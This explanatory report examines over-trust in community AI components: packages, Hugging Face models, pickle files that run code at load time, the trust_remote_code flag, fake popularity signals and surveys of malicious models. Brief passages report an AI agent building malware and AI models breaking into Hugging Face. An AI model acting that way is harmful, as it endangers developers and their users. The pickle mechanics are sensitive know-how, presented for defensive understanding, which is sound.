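# Over-trust in community-maintained AI code and pretrained models: causes, security consequences and safeguards

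## What community-made parts go into an AI system?

Developers build most AI systems largely from parts that other people have published online for anyone to use. These parts include software packages (bundles of reusable code), pretrained models (models that someone else has already trained), and the datasets and settings files that go with those models. The publishers range from Google and Alibaba to university groups and single volunteers, and most users never communicate with them. Anything a developer takes from this community and builds into an AI system is a component of that system.

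Developers who use a community-made component let a stranger's work run on their machines or shape the answers their product gives. This is usually harmless, but a malicious or damaged component can steal passwords, leak customers' data or change a model's behavior without being noticed, and it comes through the same channel as safe components.

### From the install command to the first answer

In a hypothetical example, a developer at an engineering firm wants a tool that searches the firm's manuals for passages relevant to an employee's typed question and writes a short answer from them.

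The developer begins with an install command that names four packages, which extract text from PDF files, run models, search the results and put up a web page. The installer, pip, fetches them from PyPI, a public site that distributes Python packages. Sites like this are called registries, and the one for JavaScript is npm. Each package has one or more maintainers, who look after it and can publish new versions.

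The installer also adds the packages that those four need. The package that runs models needs another one for arithmetic on large tables of numbers, that package needs several more, and so on. Packages installed only because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. If the four bring in seventy-six others, the developer knows the names of only four of the eighty packages, and has perhaps read the instructions for those.

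Next, the tool needs an embedding model so that it can search by meaning as well as by matching words. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer picks all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular model from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site that distributes models and datasets). Users and their programs downloaded the model 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the hub's own August figures.

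Most of the download consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Nobody can yet reliably work out what a model will do by reading its weights, as a programmer can by reading code. The download also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model handles and gives each unit a number, and configuration files, which contain the details the loading software needs to rebuild the model.

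A second model will write the answers. The developer chooses a recent language model whose design the installed packages do not yet support, so its repository (the folder on the hub that holds its files) also contains Python files that describe the design. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that a model's configuration can name such files, which run on the user's machine if the user has allowed it. The configuration also includes a chat template, which Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) describes as a small program that the software runs on the conversation before every reply to build the exact text that the model reads.

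Trial searches return poor results because the manuals are full of engineering jargon. The developer downloads a public dataset of technical questions, each paired with the passage that answers it, and uses it to fine-tune the embedding model. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. This adjusts the model's weights to suit the task, so the dataset's contents, good or bad, have a lasting effect on the model.

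The remaining problem is that half the manuals are scans. The developer has been using a coding agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out steps such as editing files and running commands. To handle the scans, the developer gives the agent a skill that somebody has posted online. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent follows when a task calls for it. The agent processes the scans, and the tool then answers an employee's question about how often to replace a pump seal.

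The firm's own code might come to two hundred lines. Everything else came from outside.

### Four objects of trust

Each of these components asks the developer to trust four separate things.

Most obviously, the developer depends on the author's intentions. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and contained a Python file that installed password-stealing software (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Even when the author is honest, the developer also depends on the security of the author's account. Anyone who has the password or access key can publish under the author's name, and so can add malicious code to a popular package overnight without its maintainer doing anything.

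An AI system also depends on the processes that built its files. A package on a registry is usually an archive that a build program has produced from the source code, and it can contain things that the public source does not. The gap between the original and the downloaded file is wider for models, because other people often fine-tune a laboratory's model or convert it to a different file format before it reaches the user. One such format is GGUF, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of models from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Qwen itself had published 54 of them, and others made the rest on machines that Alibaba does not control.

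Lastly, the developer trusts the site that serves the file to deliver what the author uploaded, unaltered and under the right name. This is also an assumption, because the site itself can be breached. AI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO*.

For the search tool, the trust falls as follows. The second column covers both the author's intentions and the author's account.

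| Component | Who publishes it | What process made the file | Which site serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen package | Maintainers whom the developer may have looked up | A build program packs source code into an archive | PyPI |
| Transitive dependency | Maintainers whom the developer has probably never heard of | The same | PyPI |
| Weights | A laboratory, or a user who adapted its model | Training, often followed by fine-tuning and conversion | Hugging Face |
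| Python files with the model | The owner of the model's repository | Somebody writes them, usually with no build step | Hugging Face |
| Tokenizer and configuration | The owner of the model's repository | Training software exports them; people edit them afterwards | Hugging Face |
| Dataset | A research group, a company or an individual | Collection, filtering and labelling | Hugging Face |
| Agent skill | Often a single developer | A person or an AI agent writes it | A code-sharing site or a directory of skills |

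The number of publishers matters as much as the quality of any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eighty packages independently had a one in a thousand chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7%. Real failures are not independent, because one maintainer may look after dozens of packages, and a single stolen key can then compromise them all. Even so, a risk that looks negligible for one package can be significant for a whole installation.

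### Reliance and over-trust

Relying on a component means letting one's system depend on it. Everyone who builds AI systems does this. The developer in the example would otherwise have to write eighty packages and train two models, and would probably make more mistakes than the strangers who made them. Reliance is also often reasonable, as when a package has known maintainers, a long public history and a record of fixing faults promptly.

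Over-trust is relying on a component more than the evidence about it supports. It depends on both how much the user risks and how much the user knows about the component. Running an unfamiliar model on an isolated computer with no network connection and no private files risks very little, while running it on a laptop that holds the firm's passwords risks a great deal, even though the evidence about the model is the same. A developer can reduce over-trust by checking the component more thoroughly or by limiting what it could damage.

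Over-trust does not depend on the outcome. Someone who runs unread Python files from an unknown account has over-trusted them even if no harm follows, while someone who checked carefully and still fell victim to a new kind of attack may not have. The kind of evidence also matters. A large download count suggests that a component works, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone has inspected the contents. The fake OpenAI repository had more than 200,000 downloads when HiddenLayer found it.

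People accept these risks because open publication gives them a lot in return. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that businesses and universities can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. They also save money, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) placed the best open model three points behind the best closed model on capability, at 60% of the price. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the desire for more control over how AI is designed as another reason.

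Inspection is the benefit most directly tied to trust, but models can be inspected only in part. Anyone can read the code of an open package, even if few do, and anyone can download open weights and test them. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so outsiders cannot retrace how those weights were produced.

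### The size of the ecosystem

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face, the site that serves most of the world's open models, and counted 3,273,389. That was roughly a third more than the 2.43 million or so at the start of the year. The site also holds a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn review. Huang said it had more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, when he announced that Nvidia, the chipmaker, would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

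Many of those repositories are variations on other people's models. Hugging Face's August figures, which Constellation Research quotes, include 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone, with about 180 to 210 more added every day.

Use is far more concentrated than publication. The AI Wire reports that in August 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads ever. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that the embedding model from the example took 9.1% of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models in a July snapshot. Downloads are a rough measure, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times, but this is unlikely to explain such a large skew. A fault in one of the most popular models would spread very widely, though many people might notice it,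 whereas a rarely downloaded model may have nobody to notice its faults. Even the top 1.5% of the 2.96 million repositories then on the hub is about 44,000, many more than volunteers could examine closely.

### How projects adopt models and change them

Components tend to stay in a project for years, so what happens after the first download matters too. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source Python projects through 4,988 releases on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. Starting when each project first loaded a pretrained model, they compared every release with the next, for a total of 2,814 pairs. In each pair, they counted the places where the code loads each model. A drop from two places to one counts as a removal, and a new model or a new use of an old one counts as an addition. They also tracked changes in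 the projects' ordinary packages over the same releases.

Models changed in 14.4% of the pairs and packages in 38.1%. Part of that gap arises because the researchers could detect new versions of existing packages, which make up 39% of all package changes, but not new versions of existing models. Most models carry no version number, and only 86 of the 539 in the sample had any sign of a version in their names.

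Projects mostly add models and then keep them. Of 1,426 changes to models, 89% were additions and 8% were removals. Even excluding version updates, about 62% of package changes were additions and 38% were removals. Where the use of models grew, it typically doubled, while packages in growing projects increased by 29%. The additions also tended to come late, with 8% in the first sixth of a project's recorded life and 22.5% in the last sixth.

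Developers documented only 38% of the model changes, compared with 67% of a sample of package changes. The most common reason they gave for changing models was to add a new function, such as image generation or speech recognition. Gaps in testing were a close second, a reason with no real counterpart among package changes. Developers often filled these gaps by adding another model to check or benchmark what they already had, which suggests they were quite uncertain about how the models in their projects behaved, even after building on them.

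The sample leans towards mature projects that publish regular releases, and the method misses any model named in a settings file outside the code. A search tool that one person built in a week may get better or worse care than these projects, though worse seems more likely.

Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, and developers can request a specific revision of a model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 12% of projects did so, and they saw the same pattern in their own data. If a developer doesn't specify a revision, the loading software uses the repository's current version by default, so the model can change without any change to the project's code.

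## Why do developers trust these parts with so little checking?

Developers usually check whether a component works, but much less often whether it could harm them. One reason is that a thorough check takes more effort than it is worth to a single user. Another is that developers believe somebody else has already done it.

### What developers say they check

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who had published at least one language model on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, whose GitHub projects load models from the hub. In April and May 2026, the researchers invited about 700 producers and 1,800 consumers with public email addresses on the two sites. Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers replied. The first invitations went to a random sample, but two thirds of the consumers who replied came from a second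 round aimed at people active in the previous six months. The survey's percentages are therefore rough, and they describe people who work in the open, not companies that keep their models private.

One question was about verifying the base model, the earlier model that someone adapted to make the one on offer. Respondents could give more than one method.

| How respondents verify a base model | Producers | Consumers |
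|---|---|---|
| The hub's own metadata, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

A model's publisher writes its model card, the page that describes the model, and usually chooses its tags, so a consumer who relies on them is taking the publisher's word. A dishonest uploader can easily claim that a model is based on Qwen when it isn't. Only 14 of the 95 consumers audited a model by hand or inspected its weights, and weights reveal little about how a model will behave. About one in nine did nothing to verify a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models behind it.

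The researchers also asked respondents to pick their three main worries about reusing models. Among consumers, 42.1% chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, and 31.6% chose incomplete or unclear documentation. Security vulnerabilities in weights or code ranked seventh out of eleven, at 18.9%, behind worries such as licence violations and hidden bias. Producers chose security only slightly more often, at 22.0%. Security is clearly not the first concern for most respondents, although some who worry about it will have left it out because they had only three choices.

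Consumers who want to learn about a model often find little documentation. Only 22% of producers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. Lack of time was the main reason, with 64% saying deadlines often or always got in the way. The difficulty of capturing every technical detail often or always hindered 38.5%, while 28% blamed the lack of a clear standard and 28% blamed the lack of demand. Only about 13% often or always held back information because of competitors.

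Consumers make up for the gaps by searching GitHub and discussion forums, running small experiments or switching to another model. One said that if the uncertainty remained, the model would serve only as "an experimental baseline". Small experiments are a good way to check whether a model is accurate enough for a task, but they are a poor test of safety because malicious code that comes with the model may run before it gives its first answer.

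### How popularity steers the choice

In the same survey, producers and consumers both put likes and similar signs of popularity last among ten criteria for choosing a model. These signs were critical to 2.4% of producers and 8.3% of consumers, compared with 51.2% and 40.3% for the model's size.

In earlier research, popularity plays a much larger role in developers' choices. Of the 791 developers surveyed for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% considered a project's stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, before using or contributing to it. In *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), JavaScript developers named documentation, downloads and stars among the most important factors in choosing npm packages. Researchers call these signals, which *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) describes as information that developers can easily observe. A signal is useful when it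 indicates something harder to observe, such as code quality.

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they chose models. The interviewees were experienced, since the researchers had approached the hub's most prolific uploaders. Almost all called popularity important, and most relied on it when choosing a model because they took it as a sign of the community's trust. One added that popular models tend to be better maintained. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks, while ten complained of missing details and nine of models that did not perform as claimed.

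Developers' trust in popularity was partly misplaced even then. Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card. Trusting a familiar name was not much safer, because only 199 of the 6,243 organisations on the hub had verified their identity with it.

The interviews and the 2026 survey may differ partly because users changed. The hub held about 63,000 models when Jiang and colleagues copied it in August 2022 and now holds more than three million, so users may have learned to be choosier. Part of the difference also comes from the questions. Jiang and colleagues' interviewees counted downloads as popularity, whereas Ajibode and colleagues listed downloads separately from likes, and 22.0% of producers and 13.9% of consumers called downloads critical.

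People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. A developer who sorts the hub's models by downloads and then compares the documentation of the first three can truthfully say that documentation decided the choice, even though popularity had already eliminated thousands of candidates. Few engineers like to admit that they follow the crowd, and those who spend twenty minutes on a survey about model reuse are probably more careful than most. Ajibode and colleagues warn that what people report may not match what they do. Their survey results may be an example, because only 9.8% of producers called a known organisation critical when choosing a model, yet 48.0% rely on an organisation's reputation to verify the base model.

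A tiny share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. This is to be expected if developers copy each other, but also if they all independently pick the best models, so download figures cannot show which is happening. The trade in fake popularity is better evidence that popularity affects developers' choices, since people would hardly pay for stars unless they expected the stars to influence someone.

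*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that merchants had probably sold. It looked for accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that had starred many of the same repositories within 30 days of each other. Genuine users rarely star repositories in groups like this, whereas merchants do so constantly because they have to deliver orders on time.

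They found 6.0 million suspect stars. Fake accounts also star innocent projects as cover, so the researchers counted only repositories that had clearly benefited. In at least one month, a repository had to have gained more than 50 suspect stars, making up over half of its new stars, and suspect stars also had to make up over a tenth of its total. This left 18,617 repositories. In the worst month, July 2024, they made up 16.66% of all repositories that gained 50 or more stars. Some of the 18,617 may be innocent, but about 90% had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that the method mostly caught real abuse.

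Most of the vanished repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think these repositories probably spread malware. Among the surviving repositories they sorted by hand, AI projects were the largest group after spam, at 16.6%.

Fake stars have probably affected developers' choice of components less than you would expect from these numbers. He and colleagues could link only 229 of the repositories to packages on a registry, and about 70% of those packages had no other packages that depended on them. Repositories that gained fake stars attracted slightly more real ones over the next two months, but the effect was about a fifth as large as that of real stars and later turned negative. Some people who buy stars may also care more about impressing investors or employers than developers.

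Popularity can also be faked quickly on a model hub. HiddenLayer reports that the fake OpenAI model of May 2026 reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. It had 667 likes, of which 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The company considers both the likes and the downloads almost certainly inflated, so there may be far fewer real victims than downloads. The attacker also copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. Consumers in the 2026 survey gave documentation the highest overall score of any criterion, but copying it here probably took less work than faking the likes.

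### The problems developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied the security problems that developers run into and discuss publicly. They collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models, then trained a small language model that flagged 312,868 of them as being about security. From these they drew a sample, discarded the roughly 13% that did not concern security, and sorted the remaining 753 posts into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

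The most common problem, in 34.5% of the posts, was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. The study counts this as a security problem because its broad definition includes anything that makes a system unavailable, though many people would call it a bug. Dependency problems appeared in 24.0% of the posts, most often outdated packages with known flaws. Ways for an attacker to run code appeared in 22.6%. Only 3.7% concerned data integrity, such as contaminated training data.

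These figures reflect the problems developers notice. A crash is obvious, but a stolen password or a slightly altered model may go unnoticed for months, so the low figures for models and data do not mean such problems are rare.

Developers also have fewer remedies for problems with models and data than for problems with dependencies. Nguyen and colleagues counted 201 mentions of dependency problems and 192 of solutions, such as upgrading or replacing a package. For models they counted 164 and 33, and for data 77 and six. Developers who don't know what to do about a suspect model may see less point in looking for faults, although they can usually switch to another model.

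The problems that users notice are also hard for others to find. Only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, were linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many of the rest would not merit an entry, but a developer who checks only CVE will miss much of what other users have noticed.

### What a check is worth to one user

Even a well-informed and diligent developer may have good reason to skip a check. Checking a component pays for one user only if

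cost of the check < chance of compromise × loss × chance that the check finds it.

In an invented example, a firm is about to use a model that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being malicious. A malicious model would cost the firm $500,000. An engineer could review the files in four hours, for $400, and would have a 30% chance of finding the problem. On average, the review would save the firm 1/2,000 × $500,000 × 30% = $75. That is less than the $400 it costs, so the firm skips the review.

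Small changes to these estimates would not make the review pay. The possible loss would have to exceed about $2.7 million, or the chance of compromise would have to exceed one in 375. Reviewing a whole installation would not pay either. If the eighty packages of the search tool described earlier carried the same risk and each cost as much to review, checking them all would cost $32,000 and save about $6,000 in expected losses. New versions would soon make the reviews out of date.

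For all users together, the review is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 firms in the same position use the model, and one publishes its review and the others act on it. Together they save an average of 10,000 × $75 = $750,000 for the same $400. Six firms would be enough to justify the cost. But the firm that pays gets only $75 of the benefit, and the others get theirs whether or not they contribute. Each firm therefore does best to wait for another to pay, which economists call a public goods problem.

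A model's users could in theory solve this problem by sharing the cost of a review, but most of them do not know each other. They would also have to decide whether to trust the reviewer, who may be as much a stranger to them as the model's publisher.

A firm may also leave other people's losses out of the calculation. If $300,000 of the $500,000 would fall on customers whose data leaked, and the firm expected never to compensate them, the review would be worth only $30 to it.

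Few developers can do this calculation, because nobody can tell them the chance that a particular model is malicious. The survey suggests that many think about accuracy and documentation instead. The calculation shows that skipping an expensive review can be sensible, but it doesn't show that this is why developers skip it.

It also doesn't justify skipping cheap checks. In the same invented example, a one-minute look at the publisher's name costs less than $2 and pays for itself if it reveals one compromise in a hundred. That check could well have exposed the fake OpenAI model, since the account that published it was called Open-OSS.

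### Has somebody else already looked?

A developer who skips a review because it takes too much work may still know that the risk remains and take precautions. Over-trust is more likely when the developer assumes somebody else has done the review.

Open publication encourages developers to trust code they haven't checked. In interviews for *TrustSECO* (2021), some participants gave open source code as a reason to trust a package, because anyone can read and judge it. This reasoning leads easily to the "many eyes" argument that if enough people use an open component, one of them will notice anything wrong with it, but whether that happens depends on how many users examine the component.

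Suppose a component has 10,000 users, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of reviewing it. On average one user reviews it, but the chance that nobody does is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a review finds a problem only three times in ten, as in the example above, the chance that nobody finds it is about 74%. Reducing that to 5% would take about ten reviewers on average.

More users do not necessarily make a review more likely. If a component has 100,000 users and each has a one in 100,000 chance of reviewing it, the chance that nobody has done so is still about 37%. That chance could even rise with more users, because a larger crowd makes it easier to assume that someone else has checked.

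Defenders of the argument can reply that some users have much more reason to review a component than others. A bank with tens of millions of dollars at stake would find the $400 review worthwhile, and a security company can win customers by publicizing what it finds. These reviewers have good reason to start with popular components, where a discovery matters most. HiddenLayer identified the fake OpenAI model while it was on the trending list, so the faked popularity that attracted victims may also have helped to expose it.

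Ordinary users of popular components also catch problems. Nguyen and colleagues describe how attackers hid a cryptocurrency miner in releases of Ultralytics, a widely used AI package. Users soon reported a discrepancy in the version on PyPI, and developers of other projects that depended on the package independently noticed the mining and reported it. The main discussion, where people worked out what had happened and how to respond, grew to more than 150 contributions.

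Lesser-known components get much less attention than the best-known ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted an average of 2.55 security reports per base model on Hugging Face and 1.69 per model derived from another. The gap can be much wider in individual cases. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions of all kinds, while Google's fine-tuned version of it had three.

One expert can sometimes check popular and obscure components alike. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a single researcher scanned every public model on the hub in November and found five malicious ones. This comes close to the shared check in the invented example, since one person did the work and every user of the hub could benefit. The scan came too late for some users, because the five models had already been downloaded 2,428 times.

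Expert scrutiny is most reliable for popular packages that have been public for some time, where people can read the code and would notice if it misbehaved. It is much less reliable for model weights, for obscure packages installed only as transitive dependencies, and for anything published in the last few hours.

A high download count does not guarantee safety either. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says that a repository claiming to offer a small version of Qwen2 had 28,412 downloads by 28 October 2026. The repository contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and Hugging Face's automatic scanners had missed it. Many of the downloads may not have led to infections. The security company Pluto Security uncovered the first wave of the campaign partly by luck, because the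 attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

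## How can loading a model run a stranger's code?

A model is stored as a set of files, and software has to rebuild it in memory before anyone can use it. This step, called loading, usually takes one line of Python. That line can run code written by the model's publisher, though users might reasonably expect it to do little more than copy numbers. The code may be inside the model file, if the file uses Python's pickle format, or in separate Python files that come with the model.

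### A pickle file is a list of instructions

Python programmers use pickle to save objects, which can be anything a program holds in memory, from a single number to a whole neural network. Complex objects are awkward to save as plain data because their parts refer to one another and may need special steps to set up. Pickle therefore saves instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when it loads the file.

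The instructions work on a stack, a pile of items where each new item goes on top. Most add simple values to the stack or combine values already there. But as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, some import a function from almost any Python library on the machine, and others call that function. Harmless models need such calls too, for example to run the library function that reads their weights.

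A harmless example is an ordinary model file with three extra instructions at the start:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|
| Import the function `print` | `print` |
| Add the text "Hello from the model file" | `print`, the text |
| Call the function with the text | an empty result |
| Rebuild the model (in practice, a long series of instructions) | an empty result, the model |
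| Stop and return the top item | the program now has the model |

The third instruction prints the greeting on the user's screen. The model then works normally, because Python returns only the top item and ignores the empty result beneath it. Printing a line is harmless, but the same kind of instruction could call a function that deletes files or passes a command to the operating system, and Python's standard pickle loader does not distinguish between them. The function runs before the loader returns the model to the user.

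Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tried this on popular models from Hugging Face. They added an instruction that wrote "HACKED" to a text file, then loaded the altered copies. The instruction ran in 8,190 of the 8,604 files that used pickle or a format built on it, or 95%. Most failures happened because the test machine lacked software that the unaltered model also needed. The experiment shows that almost any pickle model can carry added code, though an attacker still has to get the altered file to a victim.

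You can't always tell from a file's name that it contains pickle. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, normally saves a model as a zip archive with a pickle file inside and a file extension such as .pt or .bin. Joblib and Dill, two other Python formats, extend pickle and have the same weakness. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011.

### Formats that hold only numbers

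In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that avoids the problem by storing much less. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a safetensors file consists of a text header followed by raw numbers. The header describes how to read the numbers, and the loading software copies them into memory. No instruction in the format can call a function, so an attacker cannot add a harmful call. Independent auditors have examined safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues say experts consider it secure.

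Safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast as pickle files for all 11 models tested in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026). Pickle was faster at saving models of about a gigabyte or more, which matters mainly to people who train models rather than download them.

In 2024 most models still used pickle. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, studied a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found pickle-based formats in over 55% of its models. Casey and colleagues looked at 22,834 model files from the most downloaded repositories and classified 59% as being in unsafe formats. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Casey and colleagues counted ONNX and NumPy's format as unsafe, while Zhao and colleagues considered both safe.

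Publishers have since moved away from pickle. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used almost the same threshold but considered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle models in 929 of these 10,023 repositories (9.3%).

Part of the drop comes from this difference in age, since the earlier count included models that had been on the hub for years. The new figure shows what publishers choose now, but users may keep loading old pickle models for a long time. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version beside it for older software. Repositories with both versions had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. Some new pickle models are also very popular, including one from OpenAI that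 Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Safetensors protects users only from code in the weights file. Somebody may still have altered the numbers in that file to make the model misbehave, and no file format can prevent that. Casey and colleagues also point out that safetensors cannot store a model's architecture, the design that determines how its numbers work together. The loading software has to get the architecture elsewhere, sometimes from the publisher as Python code.

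### Python files that come with a model

Weights are useless without a program that multiplies the right numbers in the right order. For well-known architectures, the user already has this program in a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. The library reads the architecture's name from the model's configuration and uses its own code for that architecture.

The search tool's language model came with Python files because its architecture was new and not yet in the library. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, give the example of researchers who invent a new way for a model to keep track of word order. A settings file can only select methods already programmed into the library. Without the researchers' own code, every user would have to program the new method again, and a small mistake could ruin the model's answers.

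An entry in such a model's configuration maps parts of the model to Python files in its repository. When a user loads the model, Transformers reads this entry and checks whether the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. If so, it downloads the files and imports them, and importing a Python file runs it. This can happen before Transformers reads any weights.

The files run with all the user's permissions, so they can read the user's documents, use saved passwords and open network connections. Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-sharing platforms and found none that fully isolated this code from the rest of the machine. The flag also applies to the whole repository, so a user who needs only the file that describes the architecture also permits whatever else the loading process imports.

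### What 46,000 repositories contain

Siddiq and colleagues also counted how many repositories on the five platforms have custom code that runs during loading. They identified these repositories by a tag or by typical file names, so they may have included some that would load without custom code. They then checked the code with several analysis programs, including Bandit and Semgrep, which look for risky patterns in code without running it.

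| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Custom-code repositories where Bandit found a problem | Where Semgrep did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.0% | 12.5% |

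Custom code is therefore unusual, but concentrated among the models that attract the most interest. Nearly two thirds of the custom-code models on Hugging Face generate text, including DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that became famous in January 2025. Publishers created 4,898 custom-code repositories on the hub in April 2025, the busiest month, compared with a few dozen a month in late 2022. The researchers link the peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen-3 that month. By August the monthly number had fallen to 1,258.

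A repository often contains scripts that play no part in loading a model, so the researchers traced which files could run during loading and kept 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files for analysis. Most of Bandit's findings in them were trivial. On Hugging Face, 78% were uses of Python's `assert` statement to check for errors, which is poor practice in some programs but rarely dangerous.

About 65% of the weaknesses that Semgrep classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe ways of loading saved data, chiefly pickle. A user could read a repository's Python files, see nothing malicious, and still run code hidden in a pickle file that one of them loads.

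The other two programs mostly raised false or doubtful alarms. On Hugging Face, 98% of CodeQL's alerts were about the risk that an attacker could guess a secret by timing how long the code takes to compare it with another value. Variable names containing "token" may explain many of these alerts, because they are common in language-model code and programmers also use the word for access keys. YARA, which searches for the signatures of known malware, found matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and most of the others showed only that a file contained a reference to virtual machines.

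The study found plenty of careless code but no clear case of malware. This is only mildly reassuring, because code that steals a password may just read a setting and send a web request, as legitimate programs routinely do. Hugging Face also removes malicious repositories when it learns of them, so a survey of those that remain will miss some of the worst.

### What developers think the flag does

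Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions, mostly from GitHub, about the remote-code flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Many people in these discussions thought the flag let the software load descriptive information about a model, not run code from the repository. Someone who believes this has no reason to read the Python files before loading the model, or to keep passwords off the machine.

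The flag controls whether the repository's code may run, while the revision determines which version the user gets. Other developers confused the two and assumed that setting one would take care of the other.

Some developers understood the risk and refused to turn on the flag, or downloaded the files and edited them by hand. Some public model rankings banned the flag. But many discussions were about models that would not load or hosting services that did not support the flag. A developer trying to fix an error before a deadline can easily see the flag as one more setting to change until the program works.

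We can't tell from the study how common these misunderstandings are among all users. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, and the researchers kept GitHub issues and proposed code changes only if the title mentioned the flag. Developers who use the flag without trouble, whether or not they understand it, rarely appear in such a sample.

### How many models are malicious?

Zhao and colleagues monitored Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face for three months in 2024. Among 705,991 models, they found 91 malicious ones, 76 of which used pickle or a closely related format. The other 15 used Keras, a framework that lets a model include custom functions. The researchers also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. At that time, loading a dataset could run its publisher's script by default. One of the nine scripts stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser.

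Zhao and colleagues concluded that some of the code came from researchers demonstrating what was possible, rather than criminals. Casey and colleagues found a similar mixture in the same year. Of the 12,973 files they examined, 14 were malicious. Nine of them gave an outsider control of the user's machine, while the rest did things like opening a web browser or printing "pwnd!".

Ali and Case (2026) report the newest counts in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They loaded and ran models in a controlled setting and recorded what each one did to the system. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and none among 40,000 from ModelScope and Kaggle. They continued until 19 August, scanned 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

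That is about one malicious model in 2,600 in the spring and one in 2,100 over the summer, compared with one in 7,800 in 2024. This doesn't show that the danger has tripled, because the studies checked different sets of models and used different detection methods. Ali and Case checked recent uploads, while Zhao and colleagues checked everything on the hub, from which older malicious models may already have disappeared. Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 malicious models as real-world malware.

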